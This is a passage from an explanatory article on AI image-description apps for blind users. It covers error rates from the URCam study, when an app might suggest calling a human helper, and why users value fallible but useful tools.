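The URCam results suggest that users would catch few of the remaining mistakes if an app relied on them to call someone whenever they had doubts. Participants were uncertain about only 16% of the wrong names they accepted. In 100 answers, users who called someone about every accepted name they doubted would make about nine calls and catch two of the 12 remaining mistakes.

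The app therefore needs other reasons to suggest a call. It could suggest one when the question is about medicine or about anything the user has marked as dangerous, such as peaches. It could also suggest one after two failed photos, or when two models give different answers. Some systems already do part of this. Be My AI directed the Maryland participants to professionals when they asked for advice on medicines. The University of Maryland's *TRAILS Summer Fellows Develop Technology to Enhance Reliability in AI Responses* describes VerifAI, a prototype that checks its answers and can ask for a clearer photo when an answer might be inaccurate.

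If the user agrees, the app should send the photo and question to the helper so that the user doesn't have to start again. It should ask first because the photo may show more than the user knows. It's also better for the app to withhold its own answer until the helper has answered, because a volunteer who hears "this is pears, isn't it?" may glance at the tin and agree.

None of this works for a pedestrian two metres from a barrier, who has to fall back on a cane or guide dog. The device should signal immediately when it has stopped working, so that the user doesn't take its silence to mean the path is clear.

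### The case for a fallible tool

Blind people who use these apps have good reasons to accept some mistakes. One participant in the diary study used the app to explore restaurant menus without asking a waiter. Another, a Paralympic athlete, used it to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A third asked about the buttons above his seat on a plane. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him start to understand the panel, and he described that sort of access as potentially "life-changing".

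SmarterArticles cites interviews with 19 blind people by Adnin and Das, in which participants valued Be My AI's descriptions as more thorough than those sighted helpers usually gave. Users can also ask an app repeated questions about a picture without worrying about taking up a volunteer's time.

The alternative to an imperfect answer is often no answer. Someone holding one of URCam's 15 products, with no clue from touch, would guess right about 7% of the time. The names participants accepted were right 86% of the time. That is easily good enough if the worst result is the wrong flavour of sparkling water, and withholding the app until it makes no mistakes would be patronising. But if someone in the house has a peach allergy, a wrong name is more dangerous than no answer.

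Users are entitled to make that choice themselves, but they need to know how often the app is wrong about tins, medicines or control panels. They can't learn this from their own experience, because they don't notice every mistake.
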